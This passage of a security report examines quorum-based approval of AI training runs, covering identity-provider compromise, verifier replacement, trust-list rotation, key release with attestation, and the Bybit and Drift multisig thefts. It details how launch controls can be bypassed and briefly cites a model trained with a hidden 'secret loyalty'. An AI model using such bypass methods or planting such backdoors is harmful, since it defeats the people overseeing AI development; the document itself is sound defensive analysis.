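The main objection to this arrangement is that all five approvers may depend on the same administrator. At the laboratory, an administrator of the identity provider could reset the head of research's password, register a new phone for the second login step, and log in as that person. The administrator could then do the same for the heads of security and safety. Fulcio would issue three genuine certificates, and the verifier would correctly count three identities, yet one person would have approved the run. The chief executive could order the administrator to do this.

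*Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) lists three places where attackers can get a signature that looks valid, with a real incident for each: the signer's account, the identity provider and the signing tool. Only an attack on a single account leaves the laboratory's quorum intact, because it gives the attacker one vote.

An attacker may be able to forge a login token instead of resetting a password. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558, a hacking group with links to China, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, and used it to forge tokens in other people's names, which Microsoft's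 email service accepted.

Microsoft used different keys for consumer accounts and for business and government customers, but the software that checked tokens did not distinguish properly between the two types of key, so the stolen consumer key also gave access to government mailboxes. Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand and stopped altogether that year after a large outage linked to the process. No alarm warned staff that an old key was still active. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, but still did not know how Storm-0558 had obtained the key when the Board finished its review.

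Storm-0558 used its tokens to read email, not to sign anything, so the case is only indirect evidence about Sigstore. But Fulcio relies on the same type of token. Someone with the equivalent key for the laboratory's identity provider could get certificates in all five approvers' names without touching their accounts. Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, so the laboratory's administrators might notice nothing either. The confusion between consumer and business keys also shows why the trust list must name the issuer as well as the address. A verifier that checked only the address would accept a certificate obtained with a token from any identity provider that Fulcio recognises.

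### Separate providers and stronger logins

The laboratory could divide the approvers among several identity providers so that nobody can cast three votes by controlling one provider. For example, the heads of research and security could use provider A, the head of safety and the cluster manager could use provider B, and the board member could use provider C. An attacker would then need to control two providers, or provider A or B and one more approver's account. With five approvers and a quorum of three, this arrangement requires at least three providers, because if there were only two, one would serve at least three approvers.

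The providers must also be independent of each other. Okafor and colleagues point out that accounts linked to the same email address may share a single point of failure. If an approver can reset their password for provider B through the laboratory's email, whoever runs that email can take over that account too.

Okafor and colleagues built a prototype, DiVerify, that requires evidence from more than one source for each signer, such as an identity token and proof that the signer holds a particular hardware key. All the evidence must concern the same person and the same signing session, so an attacker can't combine an old stolen token with a new proof from somewhere else. They prove that if a policy requires evidence from *k* independent sources, an attacker who controls fewer than *k* of them can't satisfy it alone. Signing took less than 0.4 seconds in their tests. DiVerify can also require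 evidence that nobody has tampered with the signing tool, but the stronger versions of this check need special hardware.

Requiring a security key at every login is simpler and would defeat most attempts to steal an approver's password. It does little against the identity provider's administrators, who may be able to register another security key for the approver's account. The verifier also can't check that the approver used a security key. Sigstore recommends a second login step for every account that signs, but notes that OpenID Connect offers no way to tell whether an account has it.

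Attackers can also steal a login token after the user has logged in. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Storm-0558 captured a token through an engineer's compromised device in 2021 and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that engineer. Microsoft had recently bought the engineer's company and let the device connect without noticing that it was compromised.

### Why the log does not stop a launch

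Sigstore defends against forged identities mainly by making them visible. Fulcio publishes every certificate in a log, and verifiers reject any certificate that is not there. The head of safety can therefore run a monitor that raises an alarm when an unexpected certificate appears in their name. Sigstore provides a free monitor for Rekor's log but leaves the monitoring to users. If nobody monitors the logs, misuse may go unnoticed.

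A log entry does not prevent the run from starting, because the verifier checks that the signature is in the log, and a forged approval is logged just like a genuine one. If an administrator forges three approvals at 2:00 in the morning and submits the job at 2:05, the run may start while the approvers are asleep. They could stop it in the morning, when the 30-day run would have barely begun, and investigate. But they might take much longer to notice. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, longer than the laboratory's run. Microsoft had not detected the theft of its key, and the US State Department, a customer, discovered the intrusion because it had written its own alarm for a log that Microsoft made available only with a more expensive licence.

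The laboratory could add a one-day delay, like the one in the Securosys policy, to give its monitors time to alert approvers. This is a short delay for a job that lasts a month. The verifier would start the delay when it receives the third approval, and any approver who saw a signature they had not made could then cancel the run. The verifier should time the delay with its own clock, because somebody who controls Rekor could backdate the entries. The alarm should reach approvers outside the company's email, and cancelling a run should not require the company login. Otherwise, the administrator who forged the approvals could delete the alarms and lock the approvers out.

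### Adding a long-lived hardware key

The surest remedy is to require a second signature that the identity provider can't produce. Each approver would log in and sign through Sigstore, then sign the same manifest with a long-lived key stored on a security key or other hardware. An administrator who controlled all five accounts still couldn't produce a valid approval without the hardware keys, and a thief with three hardware keys would still need to log in as their owners.

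The verifier has to require two signatures from each person, one from their hardware key and one from their staff identity, just as it has to require both when approvers sign with two algorithms. Kyverno accepts both long-lived public keys and identities as entries, so someone could easily put five keys and five identities in one list and leave the required count at three. Three forged logins would then be enough to approve a run, and the hardware keys would add no protection.

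The hardware key also helps with the threat that quantum computers pose to elliptic curves, on which Sigstore has mostly relied. Discarding each approver's key after a few minutes doesn't help if an attacker can compute the signing key of Fulcio, the certificate service, because that key stays in use for much longer. An approver's hardware key could use the quantum-resistant algorithm ML-DSA even while Fulcio and the log still use older algorithms.

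Combining hardware keys with Sigstore brings back the work of enrolling and replacing keys, which Sigstore was chosen mainly to avoid. For a few dozen large runs a year, five hardware keys take little work to manage, and they provide most of the combined scheme's security. Sigstore adds a second check and a public or shared record. Staff identities alone might be acceptable for smaller jobs if the laboratory is willing to trust the administrators of its identity provider.

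### The public service and a private one

Anyone can use the public Sigstore service. Five people from different companies and universities hold its root keys offline. Three of the five must sign before verifiers accept new keys for services such as Fulcio or Rekor, so nobody at the laboratory could replace those services alone. The Linux Foundation's *Sigstore Announces General Availability at SigstoreCon* gives an availability target of 99.5%, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. An outage would delay approvals but wouldn't let anyone forge them.

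The public service would also publish information that the laboratory may want to keep secret. Rekor's log would show the hash of the manifest and each signer's certificate, which includes their email address. The manifest would stay private, but competitors could guess when large runs were about to start, and thieves could see whose accounts to attack.

A company can avoid this by running Sigstore privately. Red Hat, for example, offers a product based on Sigstore that companies can connect to a login provider they choose. But the company's staff would then run the identity provider, Fulcio and Rekor. The same few administrators could log in as the approvers, issue certificates without any login, and rewrite the log afterwards. A private service with no outside monitor therefore gives weak evidence to a board or regulator that does not already trust the company.

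The laboratory could keep the log private and still let outsiders detect changes to past entries. Each day, it would send the log's signed root to the board member and an outside auditor, who would check that the new root extends the previous one. The roots reveal nothing about the manifests or the approvers. An outside organisation could also hold the root keys, so that the laboratory's administrators could not replace Fulcio or Rekor. Neither measure would expose a forged login by itself. The approvers would need to check the entries in their own names, and the auditor would have to confirm that the approvers were seeing the same log as the auditor.

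### What companies already sign

AI developers already use Sigstore, but to sign finished models. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues) announced a tool that signs models of any size or format, using either Sigstore or ordinary keys and certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training program get a short-lived certificate and sign the model at the end of training. Sigstore's log helps the company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. The tool's October 2025 version was still an alpha release, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*.

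Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that comes closer to controlling what a cluster runs. This validation operator, an early proof of concept, checks a model's signature before a job can use the model. When somebody submits a job with a certain label, the operator adds a small program that runs first. If the signature is wrong, this program fails and the job does not start. The operator checks the signature against one configured identity, so it does not enforce a quorum. It also ignores jobs without the label, so a launcher could avoid the check by leaving out the label. A verifier for training runs would have to check every large job, whatever its label.

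CoSAI approved the most detailed industry guidance on model signing in September 2025, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced its release that November. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. The guidance describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, a signature protects the model's files. At the next, signatures link the model to the earlier models and other components it depends on. At the highest, signed records also describe how the developer made the model, and software checks them against the company's policies.

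The laboratory could link a finished model to the approvals for its training run by including the approved manifest's hash in the model's signed record. Before releasing the model, the laboratory could then check that three approvers had signed that manifest.

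## Who can replace the software that checks signatures

An administrator who can replace the verifier can bypass the quorum. Even if the laboratory has five honest approvers who keep their keys in hardware, the administrator can install a program that approves every request and then start any run alone, without forging a signature or stealing a key. The laboratory's cluster manager or somebody on the manager's team could do this, because the verifier runs on one of their servers.

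### What an attacker could change

An attacker doesn't need to replace the whole program. Changing one of its settings or records can be enough:

| What the attacker changes | What the attacker gains | Who normally has this power |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's code | Any job passes | The server's administrators; anyone who can release a new version |
| The trust list | The attacker's own keys count as approvers | Whoever can edit the verifier's configuration |
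| The value of *m* | One signature is enough | Whoever can edit the verifier's configuration |
| The clock | Expired approvals work again | The server's administrators; whoever runs the time service |
| The record of used approvals | An old approval starts a second run | Database and backup administrators |
| The response to an outage | Jobs start unchecked while the verifier is down | Whoever configures the connection between scheduler and verifier |

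It is easy to overlook what happens to new jobs when the verifier is down. Kubernetes lets administrators choose whether to block a job or let it go ahead when a checking program doesn't respond. If the laboratory lets jobs go ahead, an attacker only has to crash the verifier to start a run without the required signatures. The safe setting is to refuse every new job until the verifier is working again, though this causes some delay.

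The number of people an attacker really has to win over is the smallest of several numbers:

```
effective quorum = min( m,
                        people needed to change the code,
                        people needed to change the trust list,
                        people needed to change the clock, ... )
```

If three approvers must sign but one administrator can edit the trust list, the effective quorum is one. Requiring four or five signatures would slow approval without changing that.

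### Changing the rules by quorum

The first remedy is to require at least as many signatures to change the verifier's code or rules as to start a training run. If a run needed three signatures but two approvers could edit the trust list, those two could add a fake third approver and start a run.

There is a good case for requiring more signatures to change the rules than to start a run. Three dishonest approvers can start a bad run, but the other two can see it in the records and object. If the same three could also change the rules, they could remove their two colleagues and lower *m* to one. The laboratory might require four of five signatures for rule changes, as in the sample Securosys policy, so that any two approvers can block a change. A request to change the rules should also look clearly different from a request to train, because the thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange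 Bybit in 2025 got its signers to approve new wallet code disguised as a routine transfer.

The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, has a detailed procedure for changing a trust list. Its "root file" names the trusted keys and the number of signatures required, and has a version number and an expiry date. A program that trusts version *N* and receives a new root file

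1. checks that enough of the keys listed in version *N* have signed the new file, by version *N*'s threshold;
2. checks that enough of the keys listed in the new file have signed it, by the new file's threshold;
3. checks that the new version number is exactly *N* + 1;
4. stores the new file permanently and trusts it from then on;
5. repeats these steps until it finds no newer file, then stops with an error if the last one has expired.

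In the specification's example, version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 a threshold of three, so version 2 needs signatures from two keys listed in version 1 and three listed in version 2. The first set authorises the change. Requiring the second set confirms that enough people can sign under the new rule, so a mistyped key or an impossible threshold cannot lock everybody out.

A key that appears in both the old and new lists counts towards both thresholds. Suppose the head of research leaves and the laboratory replaces key-A with the successor's key-F. The holders of keys B, C, D and E can sign the new list, and their four signatures satisfy a four-of-five rule under both lists. The successor has signed nothing, so the laboratory still has to check in person, when the successor enrols, that key-F works and belongs to them.

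The version check prevents an attacker from restoring an old list on which a dismissed approver still has a vote. It also lets a verifier that was switched off for a year catch up by following the chain of signatures through every version it missed.

An attacker might instead withhold the new list, so that the verifier goes on using the old one. To do this, the attacker needs control of the server that distributes the lists, but no signing key. The old list's expiry date limits how long this can work, unless the attacker can also set back the verifier's clock. If each list lasts six months, the approvers have to sign a new one at least twice a year even when nothing has changed, which can also reveal whether anyone has lost a key. A contributor to *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, an online discussion, says that many organisations have about five root keys, require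 two or three of them, and use or replace them about every six months, mostly to make sure that nobody has lost one. According to *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide from the software company Foundries.io, a customer who loses the root key can no longer change the other keys and, once the root file expires, can no longer update its devices.

The procedure has two limits. The Update Framework advises assuming that an attacker who steals enough root keys to meet the threshold has already taken over the affected machines, and it calls safe recovery nearly impossible. The procedure starts from a root file that came with the program, so whoever installs the laboratory's verifier chooses its first trust list, and anyone who can reinstall it can choose again. The code therefore needs the same protection as the list.

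### A quorum for new code

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to AI chips. It would check what the chips are doing against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. Because the rules will need to change, the processor must accept new software, but only with the consent of several parties. Their pseudocode for this check amounts to the following:

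```
accept_update(file, signatures, signers, k)
1   h = SHA-256(file)
2   valid = { }
3   for each (name, signature) in signatures:
4       if name is not in signers, skip it
5       if name is already in valid, skip it
6       if signature matches h under signers[name], add name to valid
7       if valid contains at least k names, accept the file
8   refuse the file
```

This check counts signatures on new software in much the same way as the verifier counts them on a manifest. Line 1 ties every signature to this exact file. Lines 2 and 3 start an empty set of names and go through the signatures one at a time, while lines 4 and 5 skip unknown and repeated signers. Line 6 uses the public key on file for each name, so a signer can't supply a key of their own. Line 7 accepts the update as soon as *k* people have signed, and line 8 refuses it if the signatures run out first.

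The laboratory could use this check for its verifier, with three additions. First, the list of signers and the value of *k* should be part of the signed software or of a signed trust list, because they are inputs to the function and an attacker who can change them doesn't need to change the code. Petrie and Aarne's design allows for this, since an update can change who approves the next one. Second, the approvers sign a bare hash, so if they used the same keys for manifests, somebody could pass off an update as a manifest. Using the DSSE envelope would prevent this. Third, the function should check the version, since it would otherwise accept any old release that once had enough signatures.

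That last gap matters because an attacker could install an old, genuinely signed version of the verifier with a known flaw instead of writing malicious code. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual defence, rollback protection, in which a device keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses software with a lower one. Restoring a backup must not reset this number. The laboratory could keep similar counters for its trust list and its record of used approvals, so that a verifier restored from an old backup would detect that its data was out of date and refuse to start jobs.

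Petrie and Aarne suggest that the number of signatures needed could depend on the change, with a large majority for new software and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. At the laboratory, three approvers might be enough to change the contact address for alarms, while new code would need four. The smaller majority should never be able to change the value of *m*.

### The quorum that governs AWS's key service

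Amazon already uses a quorum of this kind to protect the rules themselves in AWS Key Management Service (KMS), a service separate from CloudHSM that stores encryption keys for AWS customers. The quorum consists of Amazon's own operators. According to AWS's *Domains and domain state*, each group of HSMs holds a "domain state", which lists the group's HSMs and secret keys, the operators and their public keys, and the quorum rule for each command.

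AWS's *Internal communication security* describes how operators send commands to a hardware security module (HSM). Each operator has a hardware token that holds their signing key. One operator writes and signs a command, then passes it to a second operator, who also signs it. The HSM looks up both public keys in its domain state, verifies the signatures, and checks that the signers satisfy the rule for that command. A rule might require two people with a particular role.

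Commands to add an operator, admit an HSM or change a quorum rule all need a quorum, and the HSM checks them against the rules already in force. An HSM first produces the new domain state without adopting it, and a further command then switches each HSM to it. The laboratory could put a waiting period between these two steps, so that every approver sees a new rule before it takes effect.

*A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) analyses this protocol with EasyCrypt, a program that checks cryptographic proofs. It considers a malicious insider who can add and remove machines and alter any message between them. The proof shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such an insider can do little more than make the system stop responding. It assumes that every group of operators large enough to approve a change includes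 at least one honest person. With a quorum of two, breaking the system would therefore take at least two dishonest operators. Mathematics cannot remove this assumption, which would apply equally to the laboratory's approvers.

The proof covers the design of the protocol but not the roughly 16,500 lines of Java that the service runs on. Almeida and colleagues report that AWS tests whether the code follows the design and, after every change, automatically checks that no function returns a secret key unencrypted. The software inside the HSMs can change too. AWS states that several parties control firmware updates and that an independent group within AWS audits and reviews this access. Since that group also works for AWS, a customer has to trust the company as a whole. The laboratory's board member would be in a similar position if the cluster manager's team both wrote and audited the verifier.

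### Releasing a key instead of answering yes

Even if the verifier is well governed, whoever controls the server can replace it with a program that approves a run without the required signatures. The laboratory can avoid relying on the verifier's approval by making the run depend on a secret that only a quorum of signers can release, such as the key that decrypts the training data.

With a yes-or-no verifier, three approvers sign the manifest, the verifier counts the signatures and the scheduler starts the job. The data is readable to the cluster throughout. With key release, the laboratory could proceed as follows:

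1. **Encrypt the data.** A program encrypts the training data with a new random key, splits the key into five Shamir shares with a threshold of three, sends one share to each approver's device, and erases the key.
2. **Prepare the machines.** The training machines create an encryption key pair in protected memory and publish the public half, with evidence of which software they have loaded.
3. **Approve.** Each approver reviews the manifest and their device checks the evidence. The device then encrypts its share so that only those machines can read it.
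4. **Start.** With three shares, the machines recover the key and decrypt the data.

If an administrator now replaces the verifier, the job may start, but the files it reads will still be encrypted. Decrypting them requires three shares of the key, which are on devices the administrator doesn't control. This protection works only if the approvers hold the shares themselves. If a central server stored the key and released it after counting signatures, that server would also be a verifier, and an attacker could replace its software to get the key.

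The protection fails if someone has a readable copy of the data. The engineer who assembled the data had one, and the approvers need to read at least a sample to judge it. Much training data also comes from the public web. The laboratory would have to encrypt the data as soon as it is ready and delete every other copy, and it is hard to prove that every other copy has been deleted.

Encrypting the training files doesn't prevent an unapproved run if somebody keeps the key from the first approved run, because they could use it to decrypt the same files. Encrypting the files again with a new key doesn't stop somebody who has already saved the decrypted files.

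The most serious weakness is that an attacker can use other training data. Lamerton and Roger created their secret loyalty with synthetic conversations, and an attacker could generate a similar set without touching the laboratory's encrypted files. The starting checkpoint is more important to protect against this attack, because an attacker who wants to corrupt the newest model needs its weights and, if they are encrypted, needs the quorum to decrypt them. But the laboratory also uses those weights to serve customers and run experiments, so many machines hold them in readable form. An attacker who trains a new model from scratch on public data needs neither the laboratory's data nor its weights.

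Preventing that as well would require chips that can't compute without a secret. Petrie and Aarne discuss encrypting firmware or tuning data that an accelerator needs to work, so that the accelerator becomes useless if someone tampers with its enclosure. They warn that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every device, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

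The laboratory would do best to use both methods. Key release protects a particular model or set of data, and the yes-or-no verifier controls access to the chips. An attacker who wanted to retrain the newest model on the laboratory's cluster would then have to defeat the verifier and find a readable copy of the weights.

### Checking which software a machine has loaded

Before an approver's device sends its share of the key, it must verify that the receiving machine is running the approved software and not a program that will copy the key. This check combines three techniques.

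**Measured boot** records what a machine loads. As the machine starts, each program computes the hash of the next one before running it and adds that hash to a running total in a security chip:

```
new total = H( old total ‖ hash of the next program )
```

Software can add to the running total of hashes but can't set it to a chosen value. A malicious program can't keep its own hash out of the total, because the previous program has already recorded that hash. If any program in the sequence changes, the final total changes too.

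**A reproducible build** links that hash to readable source code. Two people who compile the same source code may get slightly different files, because details such as the date end up in the result. If the laboratory removes these differences, every approver can compile the code independently and get the same hash. Otherwise, an approver who has read the source code still has to trust whoever compiled it.

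**Attestation** lets somebody else check the result. The chip signs the total and a random number from that person, using a key that only genuine hardware should have. The random number shows that the report is new. The person then checks the signature and compares the total with the value the approvers expect.

If the cluster's administrators make this comparison, the approvers are still relying on them. With key release, the approvers' own devices can check the report and withhold their key shares if it is wrong. With a yes-or-no verifier, attestation can reveal that somebody has replaced the program, but the scheduler will still accept answers from whatever program its administrators have connected to it. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about attestation in general, which can document what a developer ran but can't stop the developer from running something else.

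Lit Protocol already requires a quorum to approve software before it can receive keys. Its production software runs in an enclave, a part of a machine protected from the machine's own administrators. A key service gives keys only to enclaves whose software hash is on an approved list, and two of four signers must agree to add a hash. Unapproved software can start but gets no keys. Before approving a hash, the signers are supposed to confirm that the software came from reviewed source code, recompute the hash themselves, and read the changes since the last version. Lit Protocol points out that a hash is only 32 bytes and that approving it blindly would defeat the purpose.

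Its documentation describes weaknesses that the laboratory should avoid copying. An approved change takes effect immediately, so nobody has time to object. Old hashes stay on the list until two signers vote to remove them, so anyone able to install software can return to an old version without a vote. A different company, Phala, controls the list of approved operating systems with its own two-of-three quorum. An attacker who got a malicious operating system approved might be able to undermine the software running on it, so the effective quorum may be two people at Phala.

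### Attestation on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators

Attestation is much easier for the server that runs the verifier than for the cluster. If each machine has eight accelerators, the laboratory's run uses 1,250 machines, and each must produce a correct report before it receives the key. The key is needed again at each of the run's roughly 160 restarts, some at night, and the approvers can't release their shares every time. They would probably release the key to a small service, perhaps inside an HSM, that checks the reports automatically and erases the key when the manifest expires. This service would also be a verifier, so changes to its code would need the quorum of four.

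The accelerators are a further difficulty. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report in April 2025, Nvidia's early version of protected computing did not yet work across several machines, as a large training run would need. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable state attackers, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for accelerators that verify their own startup, run only signed code and can deny the host machine access to their memory. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats that processor's protections could reach the accelerators too. They also warn that an attacker might combine individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data, and that current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

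Under the draft standard, accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops the laboratory's administrators from replacing the firmware, but it gives the manufacturer a power over it that the laboratory's quorum cannot limit. Thiergart and colleagues say that new security features in hardware take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants different arrangements has to negotiate them while the chips are being designed.

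The security guarantees of commercial products also tend to exclude physical attacks, and since 2025 researchers have reported several such attacks on the protected hardware that attestation relies on. This is a serious gap for a company that wants protection from its own staff, because the people who maintain the cluster can open the machines. In an older attack that Petrie and Aarne describe, someone disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, which can make a false signature pass. Manufacturers can defend against this by designing the chip to repeat the check.

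Ansari argues that designers of hardware for governing AI should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Seals and cameras would help the laboratory, and Petrie and Aarne think that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide. But they are mainly concerned with somebody who wants to use many chips in secret, whereas with key release an attacker needs to compromise only one of the 1,250 machines, because each receives the key. The laboratory could reduce this risk by giving different machines keys to different parts of the data, but a checkpoint is harder to divide if every group of machines needs a full copy of the model.

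### A verifier that nobody can change

The laboratory could also make the verifier impossible to update, as Apple did with the HSMs that protect backups of its customers' passwords. A customer who has lost every device can recover the backup with a short code, usually their phone's passcode. Anyone could guess such a code by trying every possibility, so the HSMs allow only ten attempts and then destroy the record. *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* (Krstić, 2016) explains that five HSMs share the job. Each keeps its own count of failed attempts, and a majority must agree before the customer gets another try.

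An attacker who could load new software onto the HSMs could remove the limit. Loading software required a signing key, and using that key required a quorum of smart cards, which three organisations within Apple kept in separate safes. Before the HSMs went into service, members of all three met, compared the serial numbers on the cards and their tamper-evident bags, and declared that no other cards existed. They then destroyed the cards in a blender. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* says that the HSMs delete their private key if anyone tries to alter the software. Customers would lose their backups but could enrol again.

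The ceremony removed a power that even a unanimous quorum could have abused, but it still depends on people telling the truth. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2016), that the process mostly consists of participants asserting that they made no copies of the key, which is not quite foolproof. Krstić claimed only that there was no other known way to load new code.

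Destroying the cards works for Apple because the HSMs hold a secret. An administrator could connect a different HSM with no limit on guesses, but it wouldn't have the private key that opens existing backups. Schneier (2016), in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault*, says Apple had not built a safe way for the police to get in and would have to replace the HSM to turn the system into one. A yes-or-no verifier contains no such secret. Even if the laboratory destroyed every administration card, the cluster manager could still unplug the verifier and connect another. Apple's method would help only if the verifier held something the job needed, such as the key to the newest model's weights.

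The drawback is that nobody can repair the verifier. Green observes that if Apple finds a mistake in its program, it can only wipe the HSMs and start again. AppleInsider's *Apple's security measures in iOS detailed at Black Hat conference* also reports that any change requires commissioning new servers. Petrie and Aarne see the same drawback in giving chips a basic set of rules that nobody can revoke, because nobody could patch security flaws in those rules without the users' cooperation.

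Such flaws are likely, judging by programs that carry out the checks in The Update Framework. Intruder, a security company, lists a flaw in the framework's own Python version, which could trust a root file that had already failed verification. A version in the Go language did not check properly for rollback, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2022-29173*, so an attacker could make it install old software with known vulnerabilities. Miggo's *CVE-2025-2885* reports that *tough*, a version maintained by AWS, could trust content tied to a previous root file. The only fix recommended for *tough* was to install a newer version. If the laboratory had frozen a verifier built on any of these programs, it could not have fixed the flaw.

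Cryptography also changes. If a laboratory had destroyed its cards in 2025 and its verifier accepted only Ed25519 signatures, it would now have to replace the device to adopt ML-DSA. The laboratory's verifier also has to handle new approvers, new clusters and new kinds of training run, whereas Apple's HSMs have a narrow task that hardly changes.

It is probably better for the laboratory to keep the ability to update the verifier, but to make updates slow and conspicuous by requiring four signatures and a week's delay. The delay leaves a known flaw open for longer, so any one approver should be able to stop new runs until the flaw is fixed. The laboratory could still freeze the part of the verifier that decides whether to accept an update. That code would be short enough for outsiders to examine thoroughly, but the flaw in the Python version was in this kind of code. If the frozen code were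 wrong, the approvers would have to meet, inspect a new device and enrol their keys again. Replacing the verifier would be riskier if it also held the key to the weights, because wiping it would destroy the key. The laboratory would then need a backup of that key, also guarded by a quorum.

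## How honest approvers come to sign the wrong thing

Even if nobody can tamper with the verifier and every approver keeps their key in hardware, a bad run can start when three honest approvers misunderstand what they are signing. The verifier can't detect the mistake, because the signatures are genuine. Thieves exploited this weakness at two cryptocurrency companies that relied on a quorum, Bybit in February 2025 and Drift in April 2026. The laboratory's approvers could be misled in much the same ways.

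### Bybit: an altered signing page

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept some of its funds in a wallet that needed three signatures for any payment and ran on software from another company, Safe. A signer would propose a transfer on Safe's web page and approve it on a hardware signing device, and the page would then show the request to the other signers. On 21 February 2025, three signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to the wallet Bybit used for daily payments, but was an instruction to replace the code that enforced the three-signature rule. The thieves could then move the funds without any more signatures, and took about $1.5 billion.

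On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the thieves had compromised several signers' devices. Investigators later traced the attack to Safe, which supplied the page the signers used to approve payments. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's finding that the thieves had compromised a Safe developer's laptop, which let them alter that page. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the altered page worked normally except when Bybit's signers were about to approve a payment from this wallet. All three signers relied on the same page, so one compromised laptop at another company was enough to deceive them all.

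The signing devices should have given the signers a second chance to notice the fraud. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, says that the devices would have shown different details from the web page, but that the raw data is hard to interpret. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what the signers probably saw. Some devices could list the fields of the request, but none could translate the instruction nested inside them, and Bybit had approved a genuine transaction of similar form in January. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator who says that the signers approved the request without verifying its full details on the device. That criticism is fair, but the signers would have had to spot a few wrong values in nearly unreadable data.

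Automatic checks failed too. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server passed on a request whose signature did not match its contents, and they found that Safe has since added a check for this. The laboratory's software should check each signature against the manifest as soon as it arrives, and warn the remaining approvers if it doesn't match. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. A security researcher told Communications of the ACM that such systems struggle when attackers obtain approvals by deception, because the transactions can look normal.

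Rivas and colleagues also argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. If it had been limited to simple transfers, the signers could have read every request, and no signature could have replaced the wallet's code. The laboratory can apply the same principle by ensuring that an approval to train can never change the verifier or its trust list, whatever the manifest contains.

### Drift: approvals collected in advance

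Drift is a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could change its settings. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that thieves used misleading requests to get two members to sign approvals in advance. On 1 April 2026 the thieves used these approvals to take administrative control, made Drift accept a worthless token as security for loans, and withdrew about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes.

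A signed Solana transaction normally expires within about 90 seconds. Solana's *Durable nonces* describes a feature that removes this limit so that people can sign offline and submit later. Thirteen months before the theft, OtterSec (2025) published a procedure for making sure that no old signature was still usable. It begins by checking that no signer has a durable nonce account, which keeps approvals from expiring. The start window in the laboratory's manifest also prevents the use of old signatures, because an approval expires if nobody uses it within the week.

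Published accounts of the theft disagree on some details, but the sequence was probably this:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Accounts for non-expiring approvals appear, two of them linked to council members |
| 27 March | Drift moves to a new council configuration after a change of member, which cancels the approvals collected so far |
| 30 March | Another such account appears, a sign that the thieves have two approvals again |
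| 1 April | The thieves use the approvals |

Four Pillars, a research firm, dates the last account to the day before the theft, which would be 31 March. But it also says the thieves regained access within three days of the change on 27 March, which fits 30 March better. BlockSec, which draws on Drift's own timeline, and TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* both give 30 March.

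All these accounts agree that Drift had no delay between approval and execution on 1 April. TRM Labs says that the change on 27 March had removed an earlier delay. *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) says the same and describes the earlier delay as "typically 24 to 72 hours", but cites no evidence for the figure. BlockSec and Four Pillars report that the delay was zero but don't mention a longer one before it. Drift therefore probably lost a safeguard during a routine change of members, though the length of the old delay is uncertain. Drift first confirmed a loss of $280 million, BlockSec calculated $285.3 million from the thieves' account, and Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* later gave $295 million.

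It is also unclear whether the thieves relied on deception alone. BlockSec concluded that nobody had compromised the signers' keys. Drift's first statement, quoted in The Record's *Drift crypto platform confirms $280 million stolen in hack*, attributed the theft to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals", which does not settle the question. Drift's full account, reported in The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’*, describes a fake trading firm whose representatives spent six months befriending staff, met them at conferences in several countries and deposited $1 million. Two contributors may have installed malicious software from the firm. Malware on a signer's computer could change what the signer sees even if the key never leaves its hardware, so the laboratory's approvers should review manifests on devices they use for nothing else.

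The two thefts compare as follows:

| | Bybit | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed | Three | Two of five |
| How the thieves misled the signers | An altered page from the wallet's supplier | Requests that misrepresented their contents |
| What the signatures allowed | Replacing the code that enforced the quorum | Transferring administrative control |
| Main missing safeguards | A readable display independent of the supplier | Expiry, and a delay before execution |

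Cancelling old approvals helped at Drift but was not enough, because the thieves got new ones within days. BlockSec points out that people expect unusual administrative requests when signers are being replaced, and so are more likely to approve a false one. The laboratory should avoid approving large runs in the week it replaces an approver.

### A display the launcher does not control

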